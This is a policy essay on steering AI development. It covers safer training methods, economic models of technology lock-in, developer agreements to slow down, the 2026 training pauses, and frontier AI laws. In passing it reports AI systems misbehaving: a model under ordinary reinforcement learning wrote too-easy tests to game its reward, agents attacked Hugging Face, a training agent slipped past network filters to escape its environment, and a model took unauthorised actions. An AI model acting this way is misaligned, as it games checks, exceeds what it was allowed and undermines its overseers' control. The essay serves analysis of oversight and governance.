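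In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind tested one way of shortening the chains. Their method, MONA, rewards a step based on whether an overseer expects it to be useful, and never on what later steps achieve with it. In one experiment, a language model had to write tests for a program and then write the program itself. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write tests that were too easy, because easy tests made later success more likely. MONA prevented this. However, MONA cannot reinforce a good strategy unless the overseer recognises its value in advance, which could become a serious handicap as models discover things that people don't understand.

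A developer could adopt such a method, or the extra training stage that makes written reasoning more informative, without replacing its chips, its data or most of its software. Ordinary users could not undo changes like these, because they affect how the developer trains the model, but the developer could do so quite easily, and customers might notice only a more capable product.

### Why research favours the leading technology

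A safer method that starts behind may stay behind because researchers and investors prefer to improve the leader. Acemoglu, Aghion, Bursztyn and Hemous (2012) analysed this problem for clean and dirty technologies in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*. Unlike in Arthur's model, where technologies improve as people adopt them, researchers in this model choose to improve the technology where an invention would earn more. An invention can earn more in the more advanced technology because it builds on a higher level of productivity and, if customers can easily switch between the two technologies, reaches a larger market.

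Leaving out smaller terms, and assuming that research is equally likely to succeed in either field, the profit from clean research relative to dirty research is

(1 + q) × (A_c/A_d)^((1 − α)(ε − 1)).

A_c and A_d are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, q is a subsidy for clean research, and α is the share of machines in production. The elasticity ε measures how readily buyers switch between the two technologies when their relative price changes. If the clean technology is a quarter as productive as the dirty one, with α = 1/3 and ε = 3, clean research earns only 16% as much as dirty research. A subsidy would have to raise the profit from clean research more than sixfold to attract researchers. If the clean technology is half as productive, the subsidy only has to raise that profit two and a half times, and once it is more productive than the dirty technology, it needs no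 subsidy.

Acemoglu and his co-authors found that the best policy combines a research subsidy with a tax on the dirty technology. The subsidy redirects research, while the tax limits the damage in the meantime. Without the subsidy, the tax would have to be higher because it would also have to redirect research. Both can be temporary if the technologies are close enough substitutes (in this example, if ε is above 1.5). With weaker substitutes, use of the dirty technology keeps growing even after research has moved to the clean one, so a temporary policy cannot prevent an eventual disaster.

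How long the subsidy must last depends on the pace of research. If all research moved to the clean technology and improved it by 2% a year, closing a fourfold gap would take 70 years. At 50% a year, it would take about three and a half years. Waiting makes the task harder because research keeps improving the dirty technology, which widens the gap.

The safer methods proposed for AI differ greatly in how well they could replace ordinary agents. A model trained with MONA could do most of the same jobs. A pure predictor can replace an agent for a customer who wants an answer, but a customer who wants a job done would need extra software to act on the predictions, and the combined system would be an agent again. People buy a guardrail in addition to an agent. Better guardrails would make agents safer but also more attractive, so they would do little to move research onto another path.

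The model also assumes that everyone knows which technology is clean. A government subsidising a safer AI method would have to choose one while experts, including Brandes and his critics, still disagree about which methods are safer.

### Learning curves and solar power

Producers also get better with practice. On a learning curve, every doubling of total output since production began lowers the cost by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20%, a method that costs four times as much as its rival catches up after n doublings, where

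4 × 0.8ⁿ = 1, so n ≈ 6.2.

Total output would have to grow about 74-fold. If someone paid the full cost difference until then, the subsidy would be about 29% of all spending on the new method.

This assumes that the rival's cost stays the same. If it fell by 10% each time the new method doubled its output, the new method would need almost 12 doublings to catch up, or about 3,500 times its original output. If the rival's cost fell by 20% per doubling, as fast as the new method's, the new method would never catch up.

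Solar power did catch up. After adjusting for inflation, the price of solar panels fell from about $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, dropping by roughly 20% with each doubling of installed capacity. The investment bank Lazard estimated that electricity from a new large solar plant cost $359 per megawatt-hour in 2009, compared with $111 from a new coal plant. Its estimates for 2019 were $40 for solar and $109 for coal. Solar capacity worldwide doubled only four or five times in those ten years, so the cost of solar electricity fell considerably faster than in the example.

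Governments paid for solar power long before it could compete. Japan started subsidising rooftop panels in 1994. Germany passed a law in 2000 that guaranteed solar producers about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, many times the wholesale price of electricity, for 20 years. Chinese companies then built large factories to supply Germany and other subsidised markets.

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, an alignment researcher, doubts that policy made the difference for solar power. He accepts that solar is the best example of people deliberately developing a safer technology on different principles, but suspects that general technological progress would have brought most of the gains anyway. He compared it to plastic billiard balls, which he said people developed partly to save elephants from the ivory trade, but which won because they were much cheaper. He pointed out that solar supplied only about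 2% of the world's energy. When someone replied that renewables had reached around 40% in the European Union, he objected that this figure covered only electricity.

He is right that solar power has not replaced fossil fuels, though its share of the world's electricity rose from about 1% in 2015 to about 7% in 2024. His doubt about the cause is harder to settle, because nobody can observe a world without the subsidies. Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) found that public and private research contributed most to the fall in panel costs between 1980 and 2012, and that larger factories became almost as important after 2001. They concluded that policies to expand the market had played a key role by encouraging private research and large-scale production. Before the subsidies, panels sold mainly for uses such as satellites and remote sites, which could not have supported factories on that scale.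 Policy therefore probably made solar power cheap many years sooner, even if it would have become cheap eventually.

The comparison with AI is less encouraging. Electricity from a solar panel does the same work as electricity from coal, at least while the sun shines, but a predictor does not do the same work as an agent. Solar power also had decades to catch up with a competitor whose costs barely changed, while the leading AI method is improving very quickly, as Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 showed.

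### The case for improving present methods

Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2025 warning about readable reasoning, is sceptical of plans to steer the industry away from AI agents. He thinks it would be very hard to make a different technology competitive enough, and that other approaches could help a lot and are more likely to succeed. Gietelink Oldenziel agrees, and would rather people reduce the harms of the existing technology, build safeguards for it, or regulate or ban it.

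The practical case for this view is strong. A safeguard for present models can go into the next release, while a new technology has to match years of investment before many customers will consider it. Researchers can also test a safeguard on the systems people use. RLHF, for example, made models both better behaved and more useful, and companies adopted it without any law or agreement. If powerful AI is only a few years away, a method that needs ten years of development will arrive too late. In the discussion of Demski's proposal, one participant doubted that transparent Bayesian methods would soon compete with huge neural networks at predicting language. LawZero plans to use neural networks to approximate the Bayesian probabilities, which may narrow the gap, but it has yet to show this at scale.

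An alternative also helps only if several things happen together. Suppose there is a 40% chance that present methods turn out to be unsafe, a 50% chance that people then notice in time, a 20% chance that the alternative is ready, and a 50% chance that companies adopt it. Together, these give the alternative a 2% chance of averting a disaster. Given the same 40% chance that present methods are unsafe, a safeguard that had a 50% chance of working, and would then prevent one in five failures, would have a 4% chance. These numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on readiness. If the alternative had a 60% chance of being ready, its chance of averting a disaster would rise to 6%, making it the better investment.

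AI systems that do research could raise that chance. Another participant in the discussion suggested that even unfinished ideas are worth developing now, because future AI systems could finish them. Without those ideas, they said, the systems would have to rely more on their own judgment about what to work on. But the same systems would speed up work on the leading method, and developers would probably give that work most of their computing power.

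Another argument for an alternative is that safeguards for the present method may all fail for the same reason. Many depend on testing a model or reading its reasoning, and both become less reliable as models get better at recognising tests and need to write down less of their reasoning. Research on a different method would provide a fallback if those safeguards fail. The first few teams working on a neglected method are also likely to achieve more than a few extra teams in a crowded field.

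Most of the case against steering assumes that companies remain free to choose the more profitable method. If a law or an agreement banned that method, an alternative would only have to be good enough that companies preferred using it to breaking the rules. Governments would also find those rules easier to adopt if customers could still get much of what they wanted.

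## Agreements between developers to slow down or hold back

Developers can promise each other to hold back without waiting for a law. A company that kept such a promise alone would lose business, so each usually promises to keep to a limit only as long as its rivals do. Where the race is a stag hunt, as in the two-developer example with moderate losses from a disaster, the companies need only a believable promise. OpenAI and Anthropic moved some way towards one in the second half of 2026. Each delayed training for safety reasons and proposed limits that the whole industry could share.

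### How a conditional agreement works

An agreement needs a measure that means the same thing at every company, such as the computing power used in a training run. It also needs to set a threshold on that measure and state what a company must do before crossing it. Someone must be able to check whether the companies comply, and each company has to know how the others will respond to a breach. Private companies cannot fine each other without a contract that courts will enforce, so the others would most likely respond to a breach by no longer holding back either.

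Suppose two companies each earn 10 a month while both observe a limit. A company that breaks it secretly earns 14 a month. When the other finds out, it drops the limit too, and both earn 7 a month from then on. If T months of the contest remain and the breach stays hidden for d of them, cheating brings

14d + 7(T − d),

compared with 10T for keeping the promise. Cheating therefore pays only if the breach stays hidden for more than three-sevenths of the remaining time. With two years to go, that is more than ten months. With six months to go, it is about eleven weeks. An agreement is weakest when companies think the contest is nearly over, and faster detection makes it stronger at any stage.

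Dropping the limit in response to a rival's breach also hurts the company that does it, because it restarts the race that both wanted to avoid. A company may therefore overlook a small breach, and a rival that expects this can commit several.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

The best-known case of researchers holding back by agreement began in July 1974, when Paul Berg and ten other biologists published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. These included giving bacteria new toxin genes, and linking DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could spread disease outside the laboratory. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists,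 met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories took precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should still wait.

As far as anyone knows, no laboratory broke the moratorium. The list of experiments specified what to check for and what counted as a breach. Compliance was fairly easy to observe because an experiment did little for a biologist's career until it was published, and publication would have exposed the breach. Anyone who ignored the list risked losing grants and the respect of the people who would judge their work.

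AI companies have different incentives from the biologists, who mostly worked at universities on public money and competed for discoveries rather than customers. An accident would have endangered the biologists' own staff first, and many expected politicians to impose harsher rules if scientists did nothing. Above all, they could gain little from a secret result, whereas a frontier developer can keep a model secret and still profit from it and use it to speed up its own research.

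Commercial incentives soon followed in biology. Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, while the moratorium was still in force. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. That year the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the conference's advice into rules, but these applied only to researchers it funded. In 1977 Nicholas Wade reported in *Science* that a team at the University of California, San Francisco, had broken the rules while racing to clone the insulin gene. The team had used a loop of carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified, then destroyed the material and started again.

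Besides slowing biologists down, Asilomar allowed some experiments only if they used a safer method, with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues needed more than a year to breed a suitable strain. But the moratorium lasted only about seven months, and the dangers turned out to be smaller than many had feared, so the biologists never had to keep their promise for years while rivals grew rich by other means.

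### The pauses of summer and September 2026

AI companies began to slow down after accidents of their own. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra, and that it was pausing some work and slowing Astra's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, dated 18 August, explained that the company did this because its agents had attacked the company Hugging Face in July and because early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own safety rules. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) described a pause in frontier training and a shift of resources to safety. OpenAI's plans included securing its research environments and monitoring more of its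 models' written reasoning.

At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents it had disclosed in late July. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

OpenAI's second pause came after an agent in training escaped its test environment on 20 September. The agent, whose task was to look up information, exploited a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Chinese news site 千龙网, reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its newest models. Customers could still use ChatGPT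 and OpenAI's other public services. The company abandoned the affected training run and planned to start a new one with more measures to keep the model aligned, because the agent had escaped even though its rewards already penalised such behaviour.

The length of these pauses is less clear. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement, so the summer slowdown did not hold it back for long after that. A commenter on a forum post about Anthropic's later delay guessed that OpenAI had lost around six weeks in the autumn. OpenAI has said that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is hard to convert into weeks or dollars.

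A pause may also cost less than it seems when computing power is scarce. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop new sign-ups for its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. During a pause, chips that would have trained the next model can serve customers of the current one. Nothing suggests that OpenAI paused for this reason, but a company with more customers than it can serve gives up less by pausing than one with idle machines.

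### Amodei's plan and the endorsements

None of these pauses depended on what a rival did. The idea of a joint slowdown came up in public between OpenAI's two pauses. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that Pachocki said developers might need to slow down as AI took over more research and monitoring became less reliable. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then told a staff meeting that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

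Days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), that gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had shown him what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

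Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to admitting them whatever other companies did. Next, Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree, with help from governments, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step is to coordinate with authoritarian states. He stressed that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, and having outsiders confirm it, rather than halting training.

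He said he had not supported a slowdown in 2023 because models then had little ability to deceive people or carry out attacks, so extra time would have taught researchers little. He compared studying those models to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, much as Cotra had imagined aliens learning about people from mice. By 2026, he argued, researchers could learn a great deal from the models they had, and "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

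Altman and Elon Musk, who leads the AI developer SpaceXAI, both agreed that development needed to slow down. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would admit them too. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* supported pacing development through collective action by developers combined with government measures, and promised concrete proposals. These statements did not amount to an agreement, because the leaders had accepted a goal and one way of monitoring compliance but had not chosen a common threshold or a response to a breach.

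### Anthropic's November steps

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, which sets it apart from the earlier pauses.

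As an experiment, Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait between training a model that "advances the frontier" and using it in research meant to make later models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). Amodei proposed that the law should require every frontier developer to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, and let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding. Developers have used models for years to write code and filter data, and Amodei thinks a waiting period is a workable way to separate such help from full automation.

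Commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) debated whether the training delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a generation of models and would now use the time and chips for post-training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that faking a pause after such a public statement would probably lead someone inside the company to speak out. A third expected Amodei to keep his word unless superintelligence was less than a few months away, because cheating earlier would lose trust for little gain. This is consistent with the calculation for hidden breaches, in which a shorter contest makes cheating more attractive.

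### What a delay costs

A developer that leads by L weeks and delays by D weeks has a lead of L − D weeks if its rivals do not delay. If they delay by M weeks, its lead is L − D + M weeks. The table shows the lead after a six-week delay.

| Lead before the delay | Rivals do not delay | Rivals delay by three weeks | Rivals delay by six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 weeks | 7 weeks ahead | 10 weeks ahead | 13 weeks ahead |
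| 4 weeks | 2 weeks behind | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead |

A company with a 13-week lead can delay six weeks as a precaution and stay ahead, but one with a four-week lead would fall behind unless its rivals delayed by more than two weeks. A conditional agreement therefore helps companies most when they are close together. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

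Lost revenue can be estimated in the same way as the safety tax. If revenue doubles every year and a company always runs six weeks later than it otherwise would, it gives up about 8% of each year's revenue. That is a large loss, but well below the 29% it would give up by running six months late. The loss would be greater if customers moved to whichever company was first and stayed there.

A six-week delay in training may delay capabilities by much less than the six weeks these sums assume. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development and publishes a mathematical model of how AI could automate its own research. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he used this model to estimate that Anthropic's delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought this was slightly too low. Research continues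 during the delay, so the training run can start in January with better methods than it would have had in November.

If Lifland is right, the delay reduces Anthropic's long-term lead by less than the table implies, and it also gives the world less extra time. Anthropic's staff would still have six more weeks to work on security and alignment before the run began, though the value of that time would depend on what they achieved.

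### How much time a waiting period buys

A waiting period works differently, because it slows the research itself. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 60 days, and each one lets its researchers work 30% faster than the last. With a 60-day wait, they always use the previous model, so their work runs about 23% slower than it would have done. With a 14-day wait, they use the older model for only 14 days in every 60, and the average loss is about 5%. In neither case do they stop. (The example leaves out the further delay that builds up because slower research also makes later models arrive later.)

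*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the whole effect. The table compares their results with Lifland's median estimates.

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
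| 60 days | – | – | 126 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later | – |

All these figures come from versions of one model, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain. He also generously assumed that the 60-to-90-day rule would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to an AI model. If the rule covered only significant advances, a company could avoid it by releasing many modest upgrades.

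Even so, the estimated delays fall well short of the extra year or two that Amodei wanted, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide it. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, a year's delay would require a waiting period of nearly six months. The wait would probably have to be longer, because each day of waiting added less delay at 60 days than at 14. The agency in Amodei's proposal could impose such a wait, but a voluntary promise of two weeks is little evidence of whether companies would accept one that long. Lifland still thinks Anthropic's experiment is useful practice.

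### OpenAI's proposal and its measure

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and these limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen after a breach. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, thought it amounted to no limits at all (Downes, 2026, *People must remain in control of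 the future*).

In the proposal, OpenAI suggests perplexity as the measure. Its study of monitorability also used perplexity, and the company considers it the nearest thing it has to an IQ score for models. The week before, Pachocki had published the company's results for models going back to GPT-3.5. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. If an agreement set its limits 0.05 apart in loss, a company would have taken more than two years to get from one to the next at the old rate, but would take less than four months at the new one. Limits that looked generous in 2025 could now restrain developers several times a year.

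Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed OpenAI's perplexity data but pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that perplexity covers only pretraining. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little by this measure because most of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training. An agreement that relied on perplexity alone would have allowed the whole rise of reasoning models.

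He also warned that companies' scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total −log p of 500. If one company's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the averages per token are 2 and 2.5, which give perplexities of about 7.4 and 12.2. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove that difference, but the companies would also need to test on the same text. OpenAI used its own private code, which rivals cannot test on unless OpenAI shares it. Once a text is widely available, models may train on it and get better scores without becoming more capable in general.

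Companies could keep perplexity and add other measures. Pachocki's proposal already allowed for this, and Anthropic's chief science officer took up the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in response to OpenAI's. He considers loss excellent for research but thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks. The exchange is a small example of conditional cooperation. OpenAI disclosed data that helps competitors judge its position, and its main rival did the same within eleven days of outside analysts starting to discuss it.

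### Slowing down or changing method

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country or worldwide. A developer could meet that definition and then carry on along the same development path. The steps of 2026 differ in how far they go beyond delay:

| Step | Effect on speed | Effect on method |
|---|---|---|
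| OpenAI's September pause | Stops training, evaluation and tool use of its newest models for a time | Adds alignment measures to the new training run |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Starts the next run at least six weeks later | None required, though alignment work may alter the training |
| Waiting period of 14 days, or 60 to 90 | Keeps the newest model out of capability research for a time | Limits AI's part in building AI, but not how people train it |
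| OpenAI's proposed limits | Stop progress at each threshold until safeguards are good enough | Could favour methods that are easier to monitor |

None of these steps requires anyone to give up open-ended reinforcement learning or recurrent depth. OpenAI's proposal could still influence which methods companies choose, because a company whose models people can monitor would pass the first threshold sooner. Readable reasoning would then become a commercial advantage instead of a disadvantage, much as Asilomar rewarded laboratories for using weakened bacteria. The effect depends on a strict test of whether people can monitor a model, which OpenAI has not yet proposed.

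A limit on perplexity alone would restrain the part of training that Brandes considered relatively safe, but not the part he feared. Judging by OpenAI's study of monitorability, such a limit would help keep models dependent on written reasoning. But if developers compensated with much more reinforcement learning, their models could get better at controlling what they write, and that benefit could disappear.

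### Who would check

A company's rivals cannot verify its six-week delay. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making promises verifiable. They would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would examine training as well as finished models. They could see whether the chips reserved for pretraining were doing equivalent work, or which model had written a piece of research code during the 14 days. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators, and the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, recommends similar steps.

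Dave Karpf, who has long written about the public statements of technology executives, doubts that this will work without government power. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's comparison with banks, where supervisors sometimes sit among the employees. He argues that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills and data but a fifth of the salary would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one whom the industry paid just as well would depend on the industry. He expects the relationship to resemble the one between the energy company Enron and its accounting firm, Arthur Andersen, which failed to challenge Enron's books.

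Amodei's November essay proposes a law that would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which would meet part of this objection but leave open the question of who pays them. Developers could pay into a common fund distributed by a third party, so that no evaluator's salary depended on the company under review. In a conditional agreement, rivals also have a strong interest in good evaluators, because a lenient one at Anthropic could let the company break the agreement while OpenAI kept to it. Evaluators could be useful without satisfying every critic. In the earlier example, an evaluator who uncovered breaches within two months would make cheating unprofitable until fewer than five months of the contest remained.

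### Companies outside the agreement

If two leading developers agree to slow down, they can delay only by as much as their lead over everyone else. If the next company is ten weeks behind and keeps working at full speed, it will catch up once they have given up ten weeks. They then have to bring it into the agreement or start racing again. An agreement to stop at a fixed threshold is easier for outsiders to exploit than one where both leaders delay by the same amount, because the leaders stop when they reach the threshold while a company further back keeps closing the gap.

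Companies that make promises also have a mixed record of keeping them. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish policies on severe risks from their models, and four more joined later. At the time of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve companies had published one. This promise was easy to check and easy to keep, since it required companies to publish a document rather than delay their work. Musk's support for slowing down is less specific, because it doesn't commit SpaceXAI to any particular date or limit.

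### The antitrust problem

AI companies that agree to slow down could be accused of forming a cartel, because agreements between competitors to restrict what they offer are highly suspect under American antitrust law. The biologists at Asilomar did not face this risk because they had no products to sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

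Courts do not usually infer an agreement just because competitors act alike, and Anthropic's delay and waiting period are decisions about its own business that took effect without any promise from a rival. The legal risk grows as a promise becomes more useful for coordination. A statement such as "we will wait 60 days if you do" invites a competitor to restrict its output. The condition "if you do" makes the statement a good offer in a stag hunt, but it is also the part most likely to draw a court's scrutiny.

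Amodei said in September that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult, and he asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for talks about safety. Altman said that OpenAI could address safety without waiting for one. Both can be right, since a company can admit evaluators or publish its perplexity without a waiver, but a joint limit on training carries much more legal risk. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators (*AI & Antitrust*, 2026). A broad exemption could protect an ordinary cartel that called itself a safety measure. Evaluators could reduce the antitrust risk by telling each company only whether the others were within the limit, so that rivals did not have to exchange plans or prices.

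### Self-interest and inadequacy

Karpf's objection to evaluators is part of a broader criticism. He thinks Amodei sincerely worries about AI. But he also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was ahead of OpenAI when the first essay appeared, and that the company will revise them when they get in its way. He noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. OpenAI, by contrast, said in September that it would hold off on its own share sale that year while it continued its safety work, according to ABC News. Parekh (2026) noted in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement. Investors evidently did not see the new steps as a serious loss, although many other things affect one morning's trading.

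Karpf's charge fits some forms of restraint better than others. An equal delay for everyone preserves the leader's position, so a leader has a selfish reason to propose it. A delay that only Anthropic observes hurts Anthropic and helps its rivals. A common threshold also goes against the leader's interest, because the leader reaches it first and has to wait while others catch up. The charge is therefore a better reason to distrust a uniform waiting period than the six-week delay, whatever Amodei's motives were.

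Mowshowitz objects that the steps are too small. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls the standard that Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". Anthropic tries to stay at the frontier so that it can draw rivals into a "race to the top" on safety, but this also draws them into a faster race for capability. He does not think the trade-off is worthwhile. Lifland likewise thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and he would pause research on more capable AI as soon as possible.

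Amodei considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. A commenter on the forum post about the delay put numbers on this position. If things have an 80% chance of going well when a careful company moves quickly, and 60% when someone else does, a careful company makes matters worse by stopping alone. The commenter assumes that stopping would not change what rivals do, an assumption that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90%, stopping alone would be worthwhile as long as it had more than a two-thirds chance of persuading the others to slow down too. A company needs much less confidence to make a conditional offer, because it can pause for a few weeks and start again if nobody follows.

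## Laws and liability that change what pays

A law can bind every developer in a country, so a company that obeys it does not have to rely on its rivals' promises. Karpf, who doubts that the AI industry can restrain itself, argues that regulation shapes markets by rewarding some uses of a technology and punishing others. Even a company that wants strict rules may hesitate to follow them alone. Anthropic's own waiting period is much shorter than the one Amodei recommends for everyone. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) linked this gap to pressure from investors.

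Legislators can fine a developer for breaking a rule, make it pay for the harm it causes, or forbid it to train or sell a model until it meets some condition. Fines can apply before anyone is harmed, while liability usually comes afterwards. A condition takes effect earliest, because the developer earns nothing from the model until it meets the condition.

### How large a penalty must be

Suppose a risky training method adds G to a developer's profit, and the authorities catch a breach with probability p. A developer that cares only about money will obey the law if the fine, F, is large enough that

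p × F > G.

If the method adds $2 billion and the authorities catch one breach in four, the fine must exceed $8 billion. Better detection lowers this figure. If evaluators inside the company caught nine breaches in ten, a fine of about $2.2 billion would be enough.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the authorities catch one breach in four, the largest first fine costs a developer $250,000 on average, or one eight-thousandth of the $2 billion in extra profit. The limits were originally $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee records a similar cut in that state's bill, from $10 million to $1 million.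 Even the original fines would have been far too small to outweigh the extra profit.

The European Union's AI Act allows much larger fines. Regulators can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum is $1.5 billion, which is still less than the extra profit in the example, even if regulators catch every breach.

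A breach has other consequences. A company that lies about safety may lose customers and staff, and if its shares trade publicly, as Anthropic's have since November, its shareholders may sue. For a large developer, these consequences probably matter more than a fine of $1 million. But neither they nor the fine will discourage a developer from using a risky method that the law allows.

### What the existing rules require

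The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) came first, and New York and Illinois followed it closely. All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers will offer the same models across the country.

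| Measure | Main demands on large developers | Largest fine | Bearing on training methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | Disclosure and process only |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure and process only |
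| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, plus a yearly outside audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Disclosure and process only |
| European code of practice | Bring risks to an acceptable level before going further, file a report on each model | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act | Indirect, through risk limits and reports on monitorability |
| White House Accord | Internal safety teams and outside auditors | None | Process only |

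The state laws require each company to write its own safety framework explaining how it identifies catastrophic risks and what it does about them, but they set no limit on how much risk is acceptable. A company can weaken its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Companies can be fined for missing or false documents, unreported incidents and failures to follow their frameworks. A developer that switches to a riskier training method therefore breaks no rule unless its own framework ruled the method out. California's and New York's laws mention reinforcement learning only to count its computing power towards the threshold.

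The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law has no such ban. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the weaker requirements to pressure from the technology industry. The law still forbids large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles a licence, but the statement includes little more than names, addresses and owners, and the penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

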